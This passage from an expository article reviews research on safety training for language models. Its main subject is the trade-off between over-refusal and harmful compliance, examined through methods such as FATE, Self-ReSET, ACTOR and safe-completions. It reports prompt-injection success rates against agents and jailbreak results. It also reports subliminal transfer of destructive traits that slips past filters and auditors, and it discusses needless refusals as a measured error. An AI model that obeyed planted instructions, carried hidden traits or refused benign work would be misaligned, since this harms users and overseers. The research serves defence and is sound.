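| Imitation of the failed answer | 69.7% | 22.7% | 7.6% |
| Avoidance of the failed answer | 30.0% | 59.1% | 10.9% |
| Repair | 37.1% | 32.8% | 30.1% |

Avoidance reduces the unsafe behaviour most in this one step, but nearly all of the probability it removes goes to refusal. The update raises the probability of the other responses according to how likely they already are, regardless of which is right. A developer who corrects harmful compliance this way can therefore cause over-refusal. Repair triples the probability of the right response and makes both errors less likely.

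Some methods combine the two. With direct preference optimisation, for example, a developer can pair a repaired answer with the failure it replaces.

### Labelling the states a learner reaches

An older form of the idea comes from programs that learn by copying an expert. If a program trains only on an expert's driving, it rarely sees a car halfway off the road, because the expert seldom ends up there. Once it makes a mistake, it is in a situation its training never covered. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far before the cycle repeats.

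A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps and that the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it stays in states the expert would visit. In the worst case, it errs at every step after its first mistake. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If training instead reduces the error rate to $\varepsilon$ in the states the learner itself reaches, the expected number of mistakes is $\varepsilon T$. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.2 mistakes instead of about 2.

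The comparison between DAgger and safety training has limits. A car can steer back onto the road, but an agent that has emailed a private file to an attacker cannot retrieve it, so learning to recover helps less than learning to avoid the mistake. DAgger also keeps the expert's labels for every state, including those where the learner acted correctly, so it has some of the breadth that supporters of a fixed mixture want. It also needs an expert who can label any state on request. Safety developers seldom have one, and recent methods replace the expert with a verifier and let the model propose its own corrections.

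### How FATE chooses a repair

The most complete example is FATE (failure-trajectory evolution), the method by which Yin and colleagues train agents on repairs of their own failures. A verifier scores each trajectory, meaning the agent's whole sequence of actions, from 0 to 1 on four objectives:

- security, or whether the agent avoided harmful and planted instructions;
- utility, or whether it completed the legitimate task;
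- over-refusal control, or whether it avoided needless refusals;
- trajectory control, or whether its tool calls were valid and authorised.

A trajectory that falls short on any objective counts as a failure, so the same procedure collects errors in both directions. For each failure, the model writes eight possible repairs. The system runs and scores them as described earlier, then selects among them in stages.

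It begins by removing repairs that fall below a minimum on utility, over-refusal control or trajectory control. For a legitimate task under attack, the minimums are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. This removes repairs that merely refuse. Of those that remain, the system keeps the Pareto front, which consists of every repair that no other repair matches on all four objectives and beats on at least one. It then gives each repair $a'$ on the front a score,

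$$r(x,a') = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m\, w_m (1 - z_m),$$

where $x$ is the task, $z_m$ is the repair's result on objective $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight of that objective. The last term penalises the largest weighted shortfall, so a repair can't make up for a serious weakness with strength elsewhere. For a task under attack, the weights are 0.35 for security, 0.30 for utility, 0.15 for over-refusal control and 0.20 for trajectory control.

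The travel note shows why the system needs all these stages. The results below are invented, and $\lambda$ is set to 1:

| Repair | Security | Utility | Over-refusal control | Trajectory control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Below the minimums |
| Updates the note, then forwards it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | On the front, score 0.24 |
| Updates the note only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | On the front, score 0.92 |
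| Updates the note with errors | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Beaten by the repair above |

The repair that forwards the note passes the minimums because FATE sets none for security, and it reaches the front because no other repair has higher utility. Only the final score makes it an unlikely choice. If it were the only repair to pass the minimums, the published rule would select it. To exclude unsafe targets altogether, a developer would need to add a minimum for security.

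FATE fine-tunes the model on 2,048 selected repairs in each round. A reinforcement learning stage follows, in which the model writes new repairs in groups of eight and receives a reward for those that score above their group's average. In both stages the model sees its failed attempt and the feedback, whereas a deployed agent sees only the task. Training therefore helps on new tasks only if learning to repair failures also improves first attempts.

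### What the repairs and the filter contribute

Yin and colleagues mined failures from one set of tasks and tested on another. After two rounds, Qwen3-8B followed planted instructions in 54.0% of tests, down from 81.2%, and complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. It refused slightly fewer benign tasks (8.2%, down from 10.4%) and completed more of them (83.6%, up from 74.2%). Four other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters improved by similar amounts, and all of them refused fewer benign tasks.

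The paper's headline figure, a 33.5% cut in attack success rate (ASR), compares the trained model with the original one. A simple defence that filters the agent's tools reduced ASR to 55.2%, about a point higher than with FATE, though the agent completed fewer tasks under attack (31.2%, against 39.2% with FATE). The FATE-trained agent still obeys more than half of planted instructions, which is far from safe.

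The comparisons with other ways of using the same failures are more informative. The table covers Qwen3-8B, and all the trained versions had the same training budget.

| Training | ASR | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful compliance | Valid refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Longer ordinary training | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% | 21.9% |
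| Failed trajectories as targets | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| One random repair per failure | 64.2% | 25.8% | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| Unfiltered repairs | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Repairs selected for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Training the model to imitate its failures made it worse on every measure, as expected. Training on unfiltered repairs achieved 70% of FATE's reduction in ASR and 74% of its reduction in harmful compliance, so most of the safety gain came from asking the model to correct itself rather than from filtering the corrections. This comparison understates the role of verification, because even the unfiltered repairs relied on a verifier to find the failures and supply feedback for the repair prompt.

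Filtering for security alone came close to FATE on both safety measures, but the agent completed 28.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 39.2% for FATE. The other objectives mainly preserved usefulness. Removing only the over-refusal objective similarly lowered task completion, to 30.2%. Yin and colleagues do not report the refusal rate on benign tasks for any of these variants, so the evidence that their filter prevents over-refusal is indirect.

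Even with the filter, developers must still choose between lower ASR and higher task completion. Stricter minimums reduced ASR to 51.8% and task completion to 33.4%, while looser ones gave 58.6% and 42.1%. Some details of the paper also call for caution. For example, it reports the same four figures for training with a quarter of the usual number of verifier calls as for training with no filter, which would mean that this much checking had no effect.

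The experiment shows that corrected failures make better training data than raw failures. It leaves out the most important comparison for the wider dispute, because no version was trained on verified trajectories from tasks chosen without regard to failure, so it does not establish that failures are a better source of training data than a broad sample of tasks.

Verification also narrows the training data. If none of the eight repairs passes the minimums, the failure provides no training target, so the hardest errors may go uncorrected. Increasing the number of repairs per failure from one to eight reduced final harmful compliance from 34.4% to 12.5%, but increasing it to sixteen reduced it only slightly further, to 11.7%. A weak model may be unable to write a good repair, which might be one reason the smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, still complied with 46.9% of harmful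 requests after training.

### Starting again from the point of failure

A model that can find a correction by trial and error does not need a written one. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reasoning models. While the model reasons about a prompt, a guard model labels each token, or small piece of text, as safe or unsafe. When two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning off just after the first unsafe token and stores the fragment. The model later resumes its reasoning from this fragment. It earns a reward of 1 for answering a harmful prompt safely or for not refusing a benign one, and 0 otherwise.

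As in DAgger, the model trains in situations it reached itself, but a reward replaces the expert's label. The store holds only 256 fragments and discards the oldest first, so it reflects the model's current mistakes. Fragments the model produces while recovering do not go back into the store, which prevents a feedback loop of errors.

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with four alternatives on three models. STAR-1 and SafeChain are sets of safe reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that uses the same prompts and rewards as Self-ReSET but starts every answer from scratch. RECAP also trains models to recover from bad reasoning, but it takes that reasoning from a fixed collection of fragments. The table gives the share of WildJailbreak attacks answered safely and the share of prompts answered on XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound unsafe.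 R1-7B and R1-8B are small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Attacks, R1-7B | Harmless, R1-7B | Attacks, R1-8B | Harmless, R1-8B | Attacks, Qwen3-8B | Harmless, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 91.2% | 48.8% | 96.4% | 56.0% | 98.8% |
| STAR-1 | 75.0% | 73.6% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| SafeChain | 59.6% | 99.6% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 66.8% | 100.0% |
| DAPO | 70.5% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 91.2% | 82.8% | 98.5% |
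| RECAP | 74.9% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 80.2% | 96.2% |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 96.4% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 96.4% |

All three models answered attacks safely most often when trained with Self-ReSET. The method also reduced over-refusal on two of them, but the share of harmless prompts that Qwen3-8B answered fell by 2.4 points. Its advantage was specific to jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, R1-7B gave safe answers 85.1% of the time with Self-ReSET, compared with 86.1% with DAPO and 86.9% with RECAP.

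The comparison with RECAP suggests that keeping the errors up to date helps. Zhang and colleagues had to reproduce RECAP, and they used R1-7B to generate its unsafe fragments for all three models. When they trained R1-7B, both methods therefore started from that model's own mistakes, but only Self-ReSET collected new ones as the model changed. Self-ReSET led by 16 points on R1-7B and by less than 2 on R1-8B. The two methods also cut their fragments at different places, so the age of the errors may not explain the whole difference.

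Zhang and colleagues also report that Self-ReSET is more data-efficient than DAPO. In training curves for different numbers of prompts, it became safer with fewer prompts and improved faster. They attribute this to training more on situations where the current model goes wrong, which agrees with the gradient argument. Self-ReSET may not need less computation, though, because one prompt can supply both an ordinary attempt and a stored fragment, and the guard model has to read the reasoning as well. In the main experiment, Self-ReSET made three passes over 3,000 prompts, while DAPO made six. The curves for the two DeepSeek models rely on the same guard that supplied the training reward, so they may partly measure how well each model learned to satisfy that guard. The main results avoid this problem by using separate judges.

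Half of the 3,000 prompts are benign, but Self-ReSET stores only reasoning that became unsafe. It does not store or restart from reasoning that led to a needless refusal, and relies on the benign prompts and their reward to prevent over-refusal. XSTest is also a fairly easy check because its prompts are short questions. Gupta and colleagues found the most over-refusal on benign prompts written like jailbreaks, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

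### Who should write the correction

FATE and Self-ReSET both let the model correct itself. A stronger model should write better answers and can help with prompts that the model being trained always fails, but its answers will differ in style from that model's own. Bach and colleagues found that a mismatch in format can weaken earlier safety training even when the content is harmless. In the FATE experiment, repairs by a stronger model did worse than self-written ones on all four measures, although the description of that test does not identify the stronger model or the filter applied to its repairs.

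Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of training answers more systematically. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, using the same 10,000 safety prompts each time and changing only where the preferred and rejected answers came from. In some versions, a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) picked the best and worst answers from a pool. They then tested each model on 100 harmful prompts and measured ASR both as the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to be as harmful as possible and as the share that contained no stock refusal phrases. The table averages the results over the six models.

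| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by humans | Model's own | 57% | 86% |
| From larger open models | Model's own | 55% | 85% |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 63% |
| Chosen by humans | Rejected by humans | 26% | 74% |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 36% |
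| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% | 54% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Scores on general tests hardly differed between data sources, so the effect seems specific to safety.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can satisfy the training objective too easily when the preferred and rejected answers come from different models. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the preferred and rejected answers apart almost perfectly. The model could therefore learn to write more like GPT-4o without learning what made an answer safe. Such shortcuts are harder to find when both answers come from the same model. The researchers tried to identify the shortcut by matching the answers' length and relevance to the prompt and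 by removing formatting marks. None of these helped much, and ASR stayed between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before.

The largest gap, between 54% and 14%, reflects both who wrote the answers and how they were checked. A reward model checked the self-generated pairs, but nothing checked whether GPT-4o's answer to each prompt was better than the model's own. The comparison is fairer among the three versions that used a reward model, where ASR ranged from 14% to 28%. For some models, self-generated answers and the pool of eleven differed by only two or three prompts in 100, and by the keyword measure the larger pool did as well or better on all six models.

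The keyword measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply steers the user toward something safe. The two measures may therefore disagree because models trained on self-generated pairs learned to give safe answers while refusing less often. Wang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, which could have confirmed this. They also used the same prompts for every source and did not choose them by the model's errors, so the study provides evidence about how to correct errors but not about whether to look for them.

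### Traits that a filter does not catch

A model trained on another model's corrections can also pick up that model's other traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's preferences or harmful tendencies from unrelated data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the effect occurring even after filtering has removed every meaningful trace of the trait. The AI developer Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that neither language-model classifiers nor manual inspection could reliably detect the traits in the data. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

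A developer choosing a teacher model must therefore weigh style mismatch against the risk of passing on hidden traits. A stronger model from the student's family probably writes in a style more familiar to the student, but it can pass on hidden traits if the two share a base model. An unrelated teacher avoids that form of transfer, but its style differs more from the student's. A model that corrects its own failures cannot pick up traits from another model, though its corrections may reinforce existing tendencies that the verifier does not check for.

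An extra check may achieve little, as an experiment with agents illustrates. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher that preferred destructive actions generated 1,200 trajectories, and a keyword filter removed the visible signs of that preference. The researchers then added a language model as an auditor. It flagged all five destructive examples used to test it, but found only one trajectory to remove from the filtered data. Transfer of the trait averaged 41.8% across three training runs with the auditor and 35.5% without it. The increase is probably noise, since removing that single trajectory moved one student's transfer rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

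Filtering can have little effect even on ordinary, visible traits. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed fine-tuning examples that displayed particular habits, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, the trained OLMo models changed very little. This matters for safety because fine-tuning can shape safety behaviour too. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers traced most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not to later reinforcement learning. They caution that other model families may differ.

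Engels and Nanda, who supervised Rosser and Lee's work, propose several explanations in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026). One is that Gemini learns about the Gemini assistant during pretraining, so fine-tuning examples that identify the model as Gemini could bring out traits that don't appear in those examples. Another is that the examples left after filtering still fit one kind of assistant best, so the model adopts that assistant's other traits. If the second explanation is right, having a different teacher rewrite all the answers should remove more of a trait than dropping the prompts that display it, because dropping prompts leaves answers that all still point to the same assistant.

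Checking corrections one at a time cannot rule out effects of this kind, so a developer who trains on another model's corrections would also have to test the finished model for behaviour that none of the corrections showed.

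## Whether correcting one kind of error creates the other

A model can overgeneralize from corrections even after a filter removes those that only refuse. Over-refusal was widespread in models trained on Gupta and colleagues' harmful-only sets and on Bianchi and colleagues' mix with the largest share of safety examples. Training can reduce both over-refusal and harmful compliance if it improves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but just making the model stricter or more lenient reduces one error by increasing the other.

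### The trade-off curve

Suppose that a model gives each prompt an internal score for how harmful it seems, and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful prompts follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$, the separation. The two error rates are then

$$\text{harmful compliance} = \Phi(t-d), \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \Phi(-t),$$

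where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Lowering $t$ makes the model stricter, while raising $d$ makes it better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The table gives harmful compliance first and over-refusal second:

| Setting | Separation of 2 | Separation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 30.9% and 6.7% | 15.9% and 2.3% |
| Balanced | 15.9% and 15.9% | 6.7% and 6.7% |
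| Strict | 6.7% and 30.9% | 2.3% and 15.9% |

Plotting one error against the other for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. Each column of the table contains three points on one curve. Changing the model's strictness moves it up or down its column, and only better separation moves it to the next column.

Rearranging the formulas gives the separation from any pair of measured rates:

$$d = -\Phi^{-1}(\text{harmful compliance}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{over-refusal}).$$

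A developer can use $d$ to check whether a round of training improved the model or only shifted its balance between the two kinds of error, as long as the test prompts stay the same. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, so small differences in $d$ mean little.

Published scores for some older models show the distinction. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, a test of national security and public safety risks, gives each model a risk score on dangerous prompts and an over-refusal score on harmless look-alikes, both out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. Treating the scores as percentages gives separations of 1.86 and 1.78, so the two models erred in opposite directions but were about equally good at distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, a separation of 2.41. These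 separations are rough because the risk score is an average rather than a simple failure rate.

By the same formula, none of Gupta and colleagues' mixed training sets raised a model's separation above its starting level, although all lowered the model's attack success rate (ASR).

### Overshooting

Repeated rebalancing can also miss the right strictness. The following model is an illustration and not a fit to any data. Let $x$ be how much stricter the model is than the developer wants, so that a negative value means it is too lax. In each round the developer measures $x$ and shifts the training mixture to correct it. If $g$ is the strength of the correction, then

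$$x_{n+1} = (1-g)\,x_n.$$

At $g = 1$, one round removes the whole deviation. Starting from 8, three other strengths give:

| Strength | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.5$ | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $g = 1.5$ | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| $g = 2.2$ | 8 | −9.6 | 11.5 | −13.8 |

With $g = 0.5$, the model approaches the target from one side. With $g = 1.5$, it alternates between too strict and too lax, but the swings shrink. Above $g = 2$, each correction creates a larger error than the one it was meant to remove.

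The value of $g$ depends on how far the mixture shifts, how long training lasts and how readily the model responds. A developer therefore doesn't choose it directly, and the same rule can produce a small correction in one model and a large one in another. The first round gives an estimate, $g = 1 - x_1/x_0$. If strictness goes from 8 to −4, then $g$ is 1.5, and a correction two-thirds as large would have reached the target.

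Delay makes the problem worse. Building and checking a batch takes time, so a developer may train the current model on examples chosen from the previous model's errors. The correction then depends on the deviation one round earlier:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - g\,x_{n-1}.$$

Trying a solution of the form $x_n = r^n$ gives

$$r^2 - r + g = 0, \qquad r = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4g}}{2}.$$

When $g$ exceeds 0.25, the expression under the root is negative and $x$ swings from one side to the other. The size of each swing then changes by a factor of $\sqrt{g}$ per round, so the swings grow when $g$ exceeds 1. With a deviation of 8 in both of the first two measurements, the results are:

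| Strength, with delay | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.2$ | 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| $g = 0.5$ | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| $g = 1.2$ | 8 | −1.6 | −11.2 | −9.3 | 4.2 | 15.3 |

At $g = 0.5$ the model has the right strictness after two rounds, but the developer is still acting on the earlier reading of 4 and pushes the model past the target. The same strength caused no overshoot with fresh measurements. At $g = 1.2$ the swings grow, although they would shrink quickly with fresh measurements.

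The obvious remedies are to take small steps and to measure the model that is about to be trained, not its predecessor. If fresh measurement is impractical, the steps have to be smaller still. A minimum share for each category also helps, by limiting how far one batch can shift the model. Suppose $g = 2.2$ and the measurements are fresh, but the minimum shares cap each correction at 6. From 8, the deviation goes to 2, −2.4, 2.9 and −3.1, then keeps alternating between the last two values. The minimum shares therefore stop the deviation from growing without limit, but it still oscillates.

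The closest published counterpart comes from reinforcement learning with a limit on harmful outcomes. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and keep raising the penalty for as long as harm exceeds the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why this overshoots. In the simplest case, with $x$ now standing for the amount by which harm exceeds the limit, the learning process follows the equation of a spring with friction:

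$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha x = 0,$$

where $A$ is the friction, which comes from the shape of the objective, and $\alpha$ is the speed at which the penalty adjusts. The system oscillates when $A^2 < 4\alpha$. The penalty is a running total of past violations, so when harm returns to the limit the penalty is still high and drives it lower. Adding a term that responds to the current violation, with strength $\beta$, raises the friction from $A$ to $A + \beta$. A further term responds to how fast harm is changing. In simulated robot tasks, the improved controller damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

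More recent work still treats this as an open problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability to penalties that lag behind rapid changes in behaviour, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the basic update can oscillate. Language-model training uses similar updates. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes standard methods that adjust the weight on each safety constraint according to how far the model violates it. These methods change the reward, not the training mixture, but the exponentiated update for category shares can overshoot in the same way because it also accumulates past errors.

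### Why harmless phrases trigger refusals

Small steps help a developer settle on one point on the curve. Reaching a better curve requires a different kind of example, and research on what models learn from refusal training suggests which kind.

A training example might pair a refusal with a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception makes the request harmful, but the prompt also includes the phrase "can you help me" and mentions making a video and endorsing a product. Nothing in the example shows which part calls for the refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues "refusal triggers" and argue that they cause much over-refusal.

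To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. They then had GPT-4o produce three more versions, progressively less like the original. The first changed only the wording, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop several.

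Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse less refused 3.6% of the trigger prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, along with 96.4% of the versions least similar to the harmful training data. When benign data had 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.4% of the trigger prompts and 45.4% of the least similar versions. In both cases, the model refused prompts more often when they closely resembled the harmful training data.

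Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful prompts alone and tested it on harmless ones from Koala, a set of ordinary conversations. The prompts it refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the prompts it answered did. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the results from rewording.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 generic ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, the remedy is to train the model to answer them. Xue and colleagues compared 248 benign examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, using three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on refusals directly. Prefilled SFT puts a short cooperative opening before each refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Reinforcement learning uses a rule to check whether a response is harmful.

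The table gives refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts and the ASR on two sets of harmful ones. JailbreakBench has a harmless and a harmful half, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that are especially difficult for models.

| Method and model | Benign data | Refusals, JailbreakBench | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3 | Original model | 10% | 16.8% | 80% | 85.7% |
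| | Generic | 96% | 99.9% | 0% | 1.4% |
| | Matched | 56% | 59.2% | 3% | 8.0% |
| SFT, Qwen2.5 | Original model | 6% | 10.4% | 78% | 90.7% |
| | Generic | 90% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.5% |
| | Matched | 75% | 51.6% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Prefilled SFT, Llama 2 | Original model | 56% | 4.9% | 36% | 47.6% |
| | Generic | 92% | 99.9% | 0% | 18.2% |
| | Matched | 39% | 55.3% | 5% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 3 | Original model | 10% | 16.8% | 80% | 85.7% |
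| | Generic | 67% | 98.5% | 0% | 8.2% |
| | Matched | 18% | 57.1% | 5% | 25.3% |

After SFT on the generic data, Llama 3 refused every harmful JailbreakBench prompt, but it also refused 96% of the harmless ones. After SFT on the matched data, it refused 97% of the harmful prompts and 56% of the harmless ones. Reinforcement learning with the matched data gave the best result on this benchmark: the model refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 18% of the harmless ones.

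The matched data reduced over-refusal most on tasks far removed from safety. After SFT with generic data, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems and 99.1% of database queries. With matched data, the rates were 1.0% and 5.4%.

These gains came with a loss of safety. The matched data gave a higher ASR than the generic data in every setting, and with reinforcement learning the ASR on Sorry-Bench tripled. Part of the change was therefore that the models became more permissive overall. The trade-off formula gives a rough idea of how much. Using refusals on OR-Bench-Hard and ASR on Sorry-Bench, separation was better with the matched data in all four settings. Using the harmless half of JailbreakBench instead, it was better in three, but for Qwen2.5 it fell from about 1.3 to 1.0. Matched examples usually made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as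 more permissive, though not on every test.

The comparison changed both the number of examples and their content, and it had no arm with 248 generic examples. In another experiment that partly addresses this gap, Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the reworded triggers instead of the originals. With versions that could drop only one detail, refusals of Koala prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, close to the 57.2% with generic data, while ASR on Sorry-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Similarity to the harmful prompts thus seems to matter more than the number of examples. Such a small change in the prompts had a surprisingly large effect, and the result would be worth repeating on another model.

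The paper overstates its results in places. It says refusals fell below the original model's level, but that happened in only 2 of 20 comparisons. Its summary averages are also inconsistent, since the same untrained Llama 3 scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another. Both error measures search for refusal phrases, so they share the weakness of Wang and colleagues' keyword measure.

Xue and colleagues built the benign examples from the harmful training prompts before any over-refusal appeared, so their method doesn't require measuring the model's errors. A developer who selects harmful prompts by the model's failures could likewise add a harmless counterpart for each one, instead of waiting until the next round to find over-refusal.

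### Following the refusal direction as it moves

Other researchers have tried to correct over-refusal inside the model. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, start from the finding that a model's activations differ in a consistent way between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. They estimate this refusal direction at one layer of the network as

$$R = \text{mean activation on harmful prompts} - \text{mean activation on benign prompts}.$$

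The simplest correction would move every harmless prompt the same distance against $R$. When Dabas and colleagues trained models to do this, the outputs became nonsensical. Some harmless prompts lie close to the boundary and need only a small push. The researchers searched for the smallest shift that would turn each needless refusal into an answer, and found that it grew with the prompt's own component along $R$ (a correlation of 0.63). Their method, ACTOR, therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. If $a$ is the prompt's current activation, the target is

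$$a^{\text{target}} = a \mp \alpha\,\frac{R \cdot a}{\lVert R \rVert^2}\,R,$$

with a minus sign for harmless prompts and a plus sign for harmful ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training changes the activations, so ACTOR recalculates $R$ from the updated model at regular intervals. It also computes every target from the model's current state, which avoids the delay in the earlier illustration.

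The training data included only 100 look-alike benign prompts, 25 from each of four test collections, along with harmful and ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of harmless prompts answered, averaged over five test sets, and the share of harmful requests refused on AdvBench:

| Model | Harmless answered, before | Harmless answered, after | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after |
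|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B answered 81.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 90.7% under ACTOR, and refused the same 99.0% of harmful ones, so ACTOR's advantage is not just greater leniency. Under the trade-off formula, if Llama-2-7B had only become lenient enough to answer 90.7% of harmless prompts, its compliance with harmful ones would have risen to about 5%, not 1%. Gemma-7B's separation hardly changed (2.13 before and 2.18 after), which suggests that it mainly became more lenient.

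AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, which the Llama models almost always refused, so the results don't show whether ACTOR weakened their resistance to jailbreaks. Dabas and colleagues also did not compare ACTOR with a version that kept the first refusal direction throughout, so whether recalculating it helps is untested. Small step sizes $\alpha$ had little effect, and large ones quickly made the model unsafe. The best value for Gemma-7B was more than seven times the best value for Llama-2-13B, so a step size that suits one model could be far too large for another.

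### A commercial example

*Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by the data company Scale AI, reports results for a model at several stages of safety training. The work covers NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in four areas of risk, chosen because open models scored poorly in them or there was no public test for them. This is a coarse form of error-directed selection, but Scale did not compare it with a uniform mixture.

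In one area, deliberate misuse, Scale first fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its red team. It then added synthetic tasks and reasoning examples and trained with direct preference optimisation. On FORTRESS, with the model reasoning before it answered, the scores were:

| Stage | Adversarial risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 8.0% |
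| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | No added refusals |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced one error without increasing the other, as it would if the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The later stages mostly traded one error for the other. If we again treat the risk score as a percentage, a model that only became stricter after fine-tuning would have reached a risk of 15.3 with about 11.6% over-refusal, slightly less than the 12.5% that Scale measured. The whole process still produced a small gain, since making the original model stricter would have led to about 15% over-refusal at the same risk.

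In another test, Scale asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to sort people by guessed traits such as religion or national origin, and paired each request with a lawful version that left out the profiling. After reinforcement learning, the model declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful ones. However, it refused slightly more harmless requests than before on a separate benchmark. All these figures are Scale's own, from tests it built, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

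### Replacing the choice between refusing and complying

The trade-off curve assumes that a model either complies or refuses. OpenAI argues that this choice is part of the problem. Many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting a firework compound. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse or comply, fully answered one version of the question but refused another that asked for the same facts and sounded slightly more suspicious.

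Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores the response's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

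$$r = h \cdot s.$$

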